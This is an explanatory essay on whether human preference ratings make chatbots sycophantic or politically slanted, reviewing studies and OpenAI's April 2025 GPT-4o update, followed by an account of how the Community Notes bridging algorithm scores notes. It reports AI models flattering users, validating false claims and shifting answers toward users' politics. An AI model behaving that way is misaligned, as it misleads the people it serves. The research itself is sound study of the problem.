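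When people rate answers to their own questions, the rater is also the user. They could prefer answers that agree with them because they enjoy the validation or because they sincerely think they are in the right, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one using hypothetical scenarios and the other live conversations, participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of other answers, and either motive could explain the difference.

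Shapira and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) as evidence for the wish to please. The paper found that matching the user's beliefs helped predict which answers people preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data. But labellers in Anthropic's early interface judged replies in their own conversations, so a preference for answers that agreed with them could explain the same pattern. More tellingly, independent people sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. Even this is not clear evidence of a wish to please, since some of them may have shared the misconception or been unable to tell which answer was right.

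To separate the motives, a researcher needs raters with known positions who judge answers to other people's prompts. The PARETO dataset of Stray and colleagues has such raters, and its questions include some that lean for each policy and some that lean against it. If conservatives approve more of a liberal argument when the question sounds liberal, that would suggest they want to please the person asking. If their approval depends only on their own position, a preference for answers they agree with is the better explanation. The test might understate the effect of politeness, though, because raters have little reason to be kind to an anonymous Reddit poster.

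### How the rater pool changes the lesson

In the earlier example, raters pick their own side's answer 80% of the time. Extending it shows how much depends on the mix of raters, though the numbers are again illustrative. Each prompt reveals whether its author is on the left or the right, and raters choose between one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. With only two answers, the Bradley-Terry model fits any split exactly, so the reward lead of the answer that agrees with the author equals the log-odds that the pool chooses it.

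If authors rate the answers to their own prompts, the agreeing answer leads by 1.39 on both sides, as before. Balancing the pool between the two sides doesn't change this, because every rater judges only prompts from their own side.

Now suppose the developer assigns raters regardless of who wrote the prompt. In a balanced pool, the left-leaning answer wins $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 50\%$ of the time, so neither answer leads. In a pool that is 70% left, it wins 62% of the time on every prompt. The answer that agrees with the user then has a lead of 0.49 on left-wing prompts and −0.49 on right-wing ones.

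Finally, suppose that every rater also leans towards the answer that agrees with the asker, by 0.5 log-odds. On a left-wing prompt, left raters now choose the left-leaning answer with probability $\sigma(1.39 + 0.5) \approx 0.87$, and right raters choose it with probability $\sigma(-1.39 + 0.5) \approx 0.29$. In a balanced pool the average is 58%, so the left-leaning answer leads by 0.32 log-odds. By symmetry, the right-leaning answer has the same lead on right-wing prompts. Averaging the two camps only reduces their shared bias, from 0.5 to 0.32.

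| Who rates the answers | Lead of the agreeing answer on left-wing prompts | Lead on right-wing prompts | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors rate their own prompts | +1.39 | +1.39 | Sycophancy |
| Separate raters, 50% left | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Separate raters, 70% left | +0.49 | −0.49 | Slant |
| Separate raters, 50% left, all lean towards the asker | +0.32 | +0.32 | Sycophancy |
| Separate raters, 70% left, all lean towards the asker | +0.83 | −0.14 | Both |

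Training on the pool in the last row produces both sycophancy and slant. The average of the two leads, 0.34, measures sycophancy, because it is the part that favours the asker whichever side they are on. Half the difference between the leads, 0.48, measures slant. A developer who looked only at right-wing prompts would see a model that tends slightly to disagree with its users, and might conclude that raters do not reward agreement.

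Optimization can enlarge even the small lead in the balanced pool. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, then at $k=1$ the finished model agrees with its user 58% of the time, the same rate as the raters. At $k=3$ it agrees 73% of the time. With author-coupled labelling, the rates are 80% and 98%.

The example also assumes that prompts reveal their authors' politics perfectly. If the clues in a prompt instead pointed to the correct side only 75% of the time, the answer matching the apparent side would win $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$ of the time under author-coupled labelling, and its lead would fall from 1.39 to 0.62. If prompts contain no clues, the reward model cannot match answers to the authors' politics and can learn only a slant from their preferences.

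### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and chatbots become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the responses (author-coupled labelling) than when separate raters label them (independent labelling). They reason that if self-agreement contributes much to $B$, separate raters should weaken the bias, because they may not share the prompt author's belief.

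The difference could be large for false beliefs that only a minority hold. Suppose 30% of people believe a false claim and everyone chooses the answer matching their own belief 80% of the time. Independent raters would choose the answer that agrees with a believer 38% of the time, a lead of −0.49, so optimization would make the model correct the claim more often. If believers rated the answers to their own prompts, the agreeing answer would have a lead of 1.39, and optimization would make the error worse. For a misconception that most people share, independent raters would also favour the false answer, though less strongly than believers would.

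No published study appears to have tested the conjecture directly by training reward models on author-coupled and independent ratings of otherwise similar material. The nearest evidence comes from comparing existing datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a stronger preference for agreeable answers in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, than in a dataset called Community Alignment. They suggest that the raters' different roles explain part of the difference, but the datasets also differ in their topics, their raters' countries and how the developers generated the answers.

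Community Alignment mixes independent labelling with labelling by the people who wrote the prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that annotators judged answers both to prompts that the researchers supplied and to prompts that they wrote themselves, and that they wrote every prompt after the first turn of a conversation. A researcher could hold the raters constant by checking whether the same people reward agreement more on their own opening prompts than on the supplied ones. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people may choose to write about subjects on which they have firmer opinions. It would also reveal little about partisanship, since Stray and colleagues note that the dataset does not include political prompts.

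OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 fits the conjecture but does not test it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the model on a few users, who seemed to like it. Those users were judging answers to their own prompts too, so such a trial could easily share the bias it needed to detect.

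Sycophancy could have other causes even if the conjecture were strongly supported. Cheng and Reshidi's theoretical model in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) shows that a company can benefit from shading answers towards what a user already believes, even if agreement itself isn't rewarded. This happens when the company wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised and users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones.

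## Do preference data and trained models show the effect?

If Shapira and colleagues are right, human choices should favour answers that agree with the user, and training on those choices should make a chatbot agree more. Several groups have tested these predictions since 2023, but rarely both together and rarely on politics.

### Early tests

Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from its helpfulness section and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

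$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $a$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer $b$ does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight that raters seem to give the feature is $\alpha_i$. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same collection.

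No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so an answer that agreed with a mistaken user would gain from the agreement but lose from being untrue.

Sharma and colleagues next wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. For each, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a correction. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human and AI judgements, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

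These percentages probably overstate the problem for ordinary answers. The researchers used another Anthropic reward model to pick each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 drafts, so the falsehoods were unusually persuasive. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, compared the same answers with the explained corrections. They mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

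Optimizing answers for the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed too.

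### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

The 2023 regression treated agreement with a user the same whether the user was right or wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these cases by using an AI grader to judge how well evidence supported each claim a user made. The grader then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flagged agreement as inappropriate when the answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

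They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, and the share in which it was less agreeable. Each gap is the difference between two of these shares, in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
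| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

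Part of the preference for agreement is harmless, since raters should prefer an answer that accepts a correct claim. The gap for inappropriate agreement is much smaller than the overall gap, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that models learn to flatter from human feedback.

However, the gap is small partly because the two answers rarely differ. In HH-RLHF, both answers had the same flag for inappropriate agreement in 85% of comparisons, and a reward model can't learn about it from those comparisons. In the rest, raters chose the inappropriately agreeing answer 58% of the time, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The log-odds of those choices are about 0.32, 0.21 and 0.02, which are rough counterparts of the mixed-pair bias that Shapira and colleagues define. The first two are modest, but strong optimization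 could still amplify them.

These numbers also depend on the grader. It matched the majority human label on 92% of a test set, but when three AI models graded the same comparisons, any two gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable only 54–61% of the time. All three still found a positive overall gap in every dataset. Random grading errors would push the percentages towards 50%, so the true preference could be somewhat stronger. But an agreeable answer may win because it is friendlier or clearer.

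Tone does seem to matter. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared chosen and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other datasets. The chosen answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the assumptions in the user's question. A rater can favor sympathy without favoring agreement, but a reward model might not learn to separate the two if they often appear together.

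### Why the datasets differ

The raters in the three datasets did different tasks. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users judging answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF's raters were crowd workers who played the part of a user and chose the more helpful reply. Community Alignment, which was designed to study how people's values differ, asked annotators in five countries to compare four answers at a time.

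Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters pick a favourite, while Community Alignment annotators may think more explicitly about values. That would fit the result for invalid moral claims, where Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer and Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. But when Chatbot Arena users invited criticism of an invalid claim they had made, they too slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5 points). People who vote on their own conversations may reward agreement mainly when they want it.

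The size of the moral-claims result is uncertain. The researchers reported every category with more than 100 comparisons, and in a category near that minimum, chance alone could move the gap by about 14 points in either direction.

Chatbot Arena also has more invalid claims and more users who seem closed to disagreement, while Community Alignment has more conversations about morality and about users themselves. Language is unlikely to be the explanation, because the gap was only 0.7 points in the English section of Community Alignment.

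Community Alignment's annotators did not consistently prefer the less agreeable answer either. Those in the United States favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when a user made an invalid factual claim, though this comes from only 125 conversations. On contested claims, they favoured the less agreeable answer by 4.4 points when the claim was factual and the more agreeable one by 5.0 points when it was moral.

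The contested claims are the closest to political claims in these data, because the grader used that label where experts or reasonable people disagree. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the answer that was more accepting of such claims, especially moral ones. Self-agreement would produce this preference if the raters held the views in the prompts. But the analysis does not include the raters' political views, and a contested claim may have nothing to do with party politics.

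### Sycophancy before preference training

Even where raters reward agreement, a chatbot may have learned to agree with users earlier in its training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. It measured sycophancy in three ways: whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, adopted a user's stated opinions, or gave overly flattering personal advice.

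After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

The opinion test is the most relevant to partisanship because politics is one of its three topics. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The percentages show how often the model sided with the user.

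| Model | Before any chat training | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training added 7.2 points for Tülu 3. But OLMo 3's largest increase came later, in a stage that used automatically checkable rewards, which raters' politics could hardly have influenced directly. All three models also sided with users more than 70% of the time before chatbot training, perhaps because text that begins with someone's opinions usually continues with similar ones.

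These results are evidence against human ratings being the main source of sycophancy, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have published all their human preference data, so the preferences in these fully open recipes probably came largely from AI judges. Human ratings may also have influenced the earlier stage indirectly, because developers often use answers from existing chatbots as training examples. A new model that imitates a chatbot trained on human approval could copy its sycophancy.

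### Training on users' approval

The best-known case of a company training on its users' approval is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, noticed the problem by Sunday and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

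OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, it added that most of its tests had looked good before the release. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and gave more weight to its trial users' approval.

This is evidence from a real product that training with users' approval as one signal can produce a much more sycophantic model. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and neither account describes a version trained without the clicks.

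Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested political approval directly, but with simulated users, in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 small language models, of up to 14 billion parameters, to answer political questions from liberals, socialists, conservatives and supporters of the alt-right. One simulated user, who thinks a universal basic income would obviously reduce poverty, asks about its benefits.

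For each question, each model wrote five answers, and an AI judge predicted how the user would rate each one from 1 to 10. Half the users wrote as though their minds were made up, and the judge was told that they preferred answers that matched their ideology. The other half sounded more open, and the judge was told that they wanted balance and disliked sycophancy. The models did not see these instructions, so to earn high ratings from both groups they had to distinguish the two kinds of user by the way their messages were written.

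A separate AI judge scored how far each answer took the user's political side. These scores explained 65% of the variation in ratings from the users with fixed views. Larger models generally learned to side more selectively with those users. The rank correlation between model size and this selectivity was 0.72, but it fell as low as 0.12 when the researchers left out a single model, so the trend is fragile.

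Users with fixed views also gave higher ratings to answers with phrases such as "however", which Eshuijs and colleagues had not expected. Many answers mentioned the opposing position first and then explained why the user was right. A tester who checked only whether an answer mentioned both sides could mistake this for balance.

The experiment supports the claim that rewarding political agreement changes a model's behaviour. It cannot show that real people reward political agreement, because the researchers instructed the judge to do so. The ratings were also uncertain. When a different AI model rated the same answers, its scores were within one point of the original scores only 12% of the time.

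Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, based their simulated feedback on opinions people gave in Pew Research Center surveys. Most of their experiments tested slant by training separate models on mostly Democratic or mostly Republican feedback. In a smaller experiment, they trained each model on an equal mixture of the two and stated the user's party in every example. This resembles author-coupled labelling, except that the clue to the user's politics is explicit.

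The researchers then asked each model 160 new questions, once with the user labeled a Democrat and once with the user labeled a Republican. Mistral-7B changed its answer on 19–24% of the questions, and the changes tended to follow party lines. Qwen2.5-1.5B changed its answer on only 3–4%, with almost no political pattern, and a third model gave inconsistent results. The researchers trained each model only once, and part of Mistral's response to the party labels may have existed before training. Even so, the difference between the models suggests that balanced partisan feedback sometimes, but not always, teaches a model to match its answers to the user's politics.

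A party label is a less direct clue to a user's views than a stated opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model given only a user's identity must infer the user's opinion from a stereotype before it can agree. Real political prompts often contain opinions, and a model might adapt to those more readily than to a label.

Training can also reward agreement without any human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading rules for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of the rules rewarded answers that validated the user's views. They trained a small model on each set of rules and another on rules that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the appealing values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The researchers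 chose values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, so the result shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

### What ChatGPT's memory changes

Princeton researchers found evidence during the American midterm elections that ChatGPT adapts to its users' politics. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes their audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the vote, each participant asked the same questions through their own account, twice with memory on, which let ChatGPT draw on their earlier conversations, and twice with it off.

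Two AI judges rated each answer on a scale from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They were not told whether ChatGPT had used memory. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. If the ratings are bell-shaped, an answer with memory would favour the participant's party more than one without it about 53% of the time. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The effect of memory seemed to come mainly from what the answers emphasised. The analysis is still preliminary.

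This is personalization, and it does not demonstrate rater bias. The participants used the same model with memory on and off, and turning on memory does not retrain it. If raters had given ChatGPT a liberal slant, for example, it would appear in both sets of answers and largely cancel out in the comparison. The researchers changed only what information ChatGPT could access about the person asking. ChatGPT might have learned to use that information in a partisan way from human ratings, but it could also have learned to do so from example answers or from training meant to make it more personal.

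A shift towards the user's party is not always sycophantic, either. One Republican in Ohio, who cared most about prescription drug costs, asked whom to vote for. The judges rated the answer −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so on their scale memory made it more balanced. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating moved from 0 without memory to −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. Both cases count as movement towards the user's party, but the second is much closer to sycophancy.

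Other experiments show that information about the user can make models more likely to agree when they clearly shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of a fictional user just before the user made a doubtful claim. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average, but hardly changed when the profile described someone else. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and newer models have replaced many of the 14. The claims covered many subjects besides politics, and the fictional users expressed their preferences more plainly than most real people do.

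*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real people's conversations. Participants rated how closely two models' explanations of ten American political topics matched their own views. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary, the explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the models could infer those views. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

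### The missing link

There is reasonably good evidence that people approve more of answers that support their own political side, and that a model can learn to take its user's side if its reward depends on doing so. As for the steps in between, two of the three preference datasets show a modest preference for unwarranted agreement, and some reward models score persuasive falsehoods above corrections. But these findings come from different raters and models, and usually concern subjects other than politics.

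None of these studies trained a reward model on the choices of real people with known politics and then checked whether it favoured agreement with both left-wing and right-wing users. They therefore don't show whether partisan ratings produce a reward model that favours whichever side the user is on. The existing data cannot answer this either. The raters in the PARETO dataset, whose positions are recorded, judged answers to strangers' questions. Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own questions, but the analysis of their votes does not include their politics.

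Chatbot Arena's large gap on contested moral claims makes it plausible that people would reward political agreement in their own conversations. If so, a reward model trained on their choices would probably learn some political sycophancy. It is much less likely that partisan raters explain most of the political sycophancy in current models, because Yang and colleagues' models mostly sided with their users before preference training.

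## How does Community Notes separate broad agreement from viewpoint?

Community Notes records who gave each rating. Its algorithm compares each rater's history with everyone else's to estimate how much of each rating comes from viewpoint, then scores notes on the approval that viewpoint does not explain. The standard loss for a reward model does not include who gave each rating, so it cannot be used to distinguish a divided pool of raters from a noisy one.

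### Why Community Notes does not just count votes

Contributors, who are ordinary X users, rate each other's notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". If a note's ratings meet certain criteria, X shows it to everyone under the post. According to X's *Introduction* to the programme, the company does not write or rate notes, and moderates them only when they break its rules.

In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall that the Birdwatch pilot began in January 2021 with a much simpler rule: a note passed if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Both this rule and a simple majority have two weaknesses. If 90% of the raters belong to one camp, a note that only this camp likes will pass, even if it is misleading. Organized groups can also vote notes up or down, and anyone planning to do so can study the ratings and code, which are public. Baxter, who led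 the machine-learning work, said that under these conditions the team couldn't "naively add up the votes". They tried several alternatives, including variants of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links, before settling on bridging.

The idea of rewarding approval from people who usually disagree is older than Community Notes. YourView, a website that ran before Australia's 2013 election, gave commenters more credibility when people on the other side of an issue approved of their comments. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) trace the term "bridging-based ranking" to a white paper that appeared while they were developing their algorithm.

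The argument for bridging is that partisanship can explain why one side likes a note but cannot easily explain why both do. Baxter goes further, saying that people who have often disagreed tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. This claim about people's behavior needs to be tested separately from the mathematics.

### The model

Matrix factorization models a table of ratings using a few numbers for each rater and each item. Companies often use it to recommend films or products by predicting what each person will like. Community Notes instead uses it to give each note one score that is the same for everybody.

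As Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, explain, the algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

- $\mu$, the global mean, is the general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful.
- $i_u$, the rater intercept, is high for someone who rates most notes as helpful and low for a harsh rater.
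- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they have opposite signs, it lowers the rating.
- $i_n$, the note intercept, is the common score: the part of the note's rating left after viewpoint and the raters' generosity are accounted for.

The algorithm chooses all these numbers together by minimizing

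$$\sum_{(u,n)\ \text{rated}} (r_{un} - \hat r_{un})^2 \;+\; \lambda_i\big(\mu^2 + \textstyle\sum_u i_u^2 + \sum_n i_n^2\big) \;+\; \lambda_f\big(\textstyle\sum_u f_u^2 + \sum_n f_n^2\big).$$

The first sum measures how badly the predictions fit the actual ratings. The other terms are penalties that keep the estimated numbers small unless larger ones fit the ratings enough better to outweigh the penalty. The intercept penalty $\lambda_i$ is 0.15, five times the factor penalty $\lambda_f$ of 0.03. Wojcik and colleagues published these weights in 2022, and *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the same ones for the current core algorithm. The algorithm now estimates about 9 million numbers for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X reruns it every hour.

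### Three notes and two camps

Suppose 90 raters are on the left and 10 are on the right. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the global mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous ($i_u = 0$), and earlier ratings have put left-wing raters at $f_u = -1$ and right-wing raters at $f_u = +1$. If we leave out the penalties for now, the model can fit the ratings of three notes exactly.

| Note | Left-wing ratings | Right-wing ratings | Share "helpful" | Common score $i_n$ | Viewpoint factor $f_n$ |
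|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, liked by both camps | 1 | 1 | 100% | +0.5 | 0 |
| B, liked by the left only | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0 | −0.5 |
| C, liked by neither | 0 | 0 | 0% | −0.5 | 0 |

Notes A and C get the same reception from both camps, so the model attributes their whole difference from the mean to the common score. For note B, the viewpoint term accounts for the whole difference. It adds $(-1)\times(-0.5) = 0.5$ to the prediction for left-wing raters and subtracts 0.5 for right-wing ones, which gives the observed ratings of 1 and 0 with a common score of zero. B would easily have passed the old 84% rule.

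If $L$ and $R$ are the average ratings from the two camps, the general solution in this example is

$$i_n = \frac{L+R}{2} - 0.5, \qquad f_n = \frac{R-L}{2}.$$

If the centre of the axis is exactly midway between the camps, the number of raters in each camp does not affect a note's common score or viewpoint factor. For example, a note that 80% of the left and 60% of the right find helpful gets a common score of 0.2 and a slightly left-leaning factor of −0.1, whether the pool is split 90:10 or 50:50. However, the algorithm may not place the centre exactly midway.

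### How the algorithm finds the camps

Baxter and colleagues stress that the Community Notes algorithm relies entirely on rating histories and has no built-in political axis. Community Notes does not ask contributors how they vote.

Suppose two raters keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes. Intercepts cannot explain this pattern, because a rater's intercept raises or lowers all of that person's predicted ratings together, and a note's intercept does the same to everyone's predictions for that note. The model fits better if it gives the two raters factors with opposite signs and gives each note's factor the sign of the rater who liked it. A third rater who usually agrees with the first will then fit best with the first rater's sign. The algorithm makes many small adjustments like these across the whole table of ratings, each reducing the total loss, until most raters who rate alike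 have factors with the same sign.

The signs of the factors are arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every factor would leave all the products and predictions the same, so someone has to look at the notes to learn which end of the axis is left-wing. The axis is whichever single division best explains the ratings. That division isn't necessarily about party, and could in principle separate people who want sources from people who want brevity.

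Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the penalty keeps new raters close to the centre, so the model treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes to show otherwise. A strongly partisan newcomer can therefore count as neutral at first.

A single number is a crude description of a person's politics, and most participants in the PARETO study held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor, but it reduced the error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one to avoid fitting noise in a small dataset. They expected to add more as the programme grew. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's documentation still describes a single factor and says more are expected.

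### Why the common score is hard to earn

The algorithm penalizes intercepts more heavily than viewpoint factors, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they thought publishing a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one. The penalty matters most when only one camp has rated a note.

Suppose many left-wing raters at $f_u=-1$ have found a note helpful and nobody on the right has rated it. Their ratings are 0.5 above the mean, so any pair with $i_n - f_n = 0.5$ fits them perfectly. The note could be excellent, or it could just be left-wing. The fitted pair is the one that minimizes the penalty $0.15\,i_n^2 + 0.03\,f_n^2$, so $i_n \approx 0.08$ and $f_n \approx -0.42$. If the two penalties were equal, the common score $i_n$ would be 0.25. More praise from the left would hardly change the result, but ratings from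 the right would show which explanation was correct.

To appear on a post, a note needs a common score of at least 0.40. Laprevotte reports that the absolute value of its viewpoint factor must also be below 0.5, and that it must pass further checks, including a minimum surplus of "helpful" over "not helpful" ratings. The 0.40 threshold has not changed since 2022. The threshold for labelling a note "not helpful" was −0.08 then, and Alimohammadi and colleagues give it as −0.05. Notes that score between the "helpful" and "not helpful" thresholds need more ratings. X locks a note's status two weeks after the note is written. Since late 2025, X has also run a second scoring model, under which notes can appear with fewer ratings.

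The penalty also holds down the score of any note with few ratings. Let $k$ be the number of ratings and $\bar r$ the average amount by which they exceed what the rest of the model predicts. With everything else fixed, Laprevotte shows that

$$i_n = \bar r \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}.$$

The penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine extra ratings that were neither better nor worse than expected. The 8.97 is the penalty of 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, which is about 60. For note A in the table, $\bar r$ is 0.5, the highest value possible in that example. If all its ratings were "helpful", its score would be 0.18 after five ratings and 0.35 after 20, and it would need 36 to reach 0.40.

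This caution makes sense for a note with five ratings, since five people can easily agree by chance or by arrangement. But many good notes may never receive enough ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had failed only the 0.40 test in his reconstruction of the algorithm. He found that 33.7% would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. Of the older notes in this group, 44% received no ratings from eligible raters after the first day.

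A "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. For a note with a factor of −0.3, the model predicts a rating of $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$ from a left-wing rater before counting the note's score, so a "helpful" rating from the left exceeds the prediction by only 0.2. The same rating from the right exceeds it by 0.8. If the note's score is 0.35, the left-wing rating pulls it down and the right-wing one pushes it up. Laprevotte considers this a defect, because extra support can make a note lose its place on a post. It also follows directly from giving more weight to approval the model did not predict, which is how the method achieves bridging.

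The penalties also affect the overall pattern of scores. When Wojcik and colleagues plotted common scores against viewpoint factors, the notes formed a rough diamond, with the highest and lowest scores near the centre of the viewpoint axis. Baxter says the algorithm itself creates some of that shape, and that different penalties might have produced a curved diamond or a star. He still expects that most notes would fail to win agreement across viewpoints under any similar method.

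### The centre of the axis

In the table, note B scored zero because the example put the centre of the axis midway between the two camps. The ratings cannot show that this is the right place. For any constant $c$,

$$(i_n + c f_n) + (f_u - c) f_n = i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Subtracting $c$ from every rater's factor and adding $c f_n$ to each note's common score therefore leaves every predicted rating unchanged.

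If $c = -0.8$, the left-wing raters move from −1 to −0.2, which is nearly neutral, and the right-wing raters move from +1 to +1.8, which is extreme. The model still predicts that the left will rate Note B 1 and the right will rate it 0, but the note's common score becomes $0 + (-0.8)\times(-0.5) = 0.40$. That is high enough for publication, although the note's factor still fails the separate test.

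This shift puts the centre at the average rater, who was originally at −0.8 in the 90:10 pool. B's new score of 0.40 equals its 90% approval minus the global mean of 0.5. With the centre at the average rater, the common score is the average rating again and no longer rewards agreement across viewpoints.

Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that this problem is general. If two notes have different viewpoint factors, some choice of centre will reverse the order of their common scores without changing any rating, so no method can work out the correct order from ratings alone. The model has other ambiguities. For example, doubling every rater's factor and halving every note's also leaves the ratings unchanged. But Gamba and colleagues show that only the choice of centre affects how notes rank.

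Community Notes does produce a single answer, because the penalties favour one centre over the others. At the minimum of the loss above, the numbers must satisfy

$$0.03 \sum_u f_u = 0.15 \sum_n i_n f_n.$$

If common scores are unrelated to viewpoint factors, the right-hand side is zero, so the raters' factors must also average zero. The penalty on rater factors therefore pulls the centre towards the average rater. The penalty on note intercepts pulls it towards the point where neither side's notes score higher. Gamba and colleagues prove that, when the two sides' notes are equally good on average and the penalties are weak, the centre ends up between true neutrality and the average rater.

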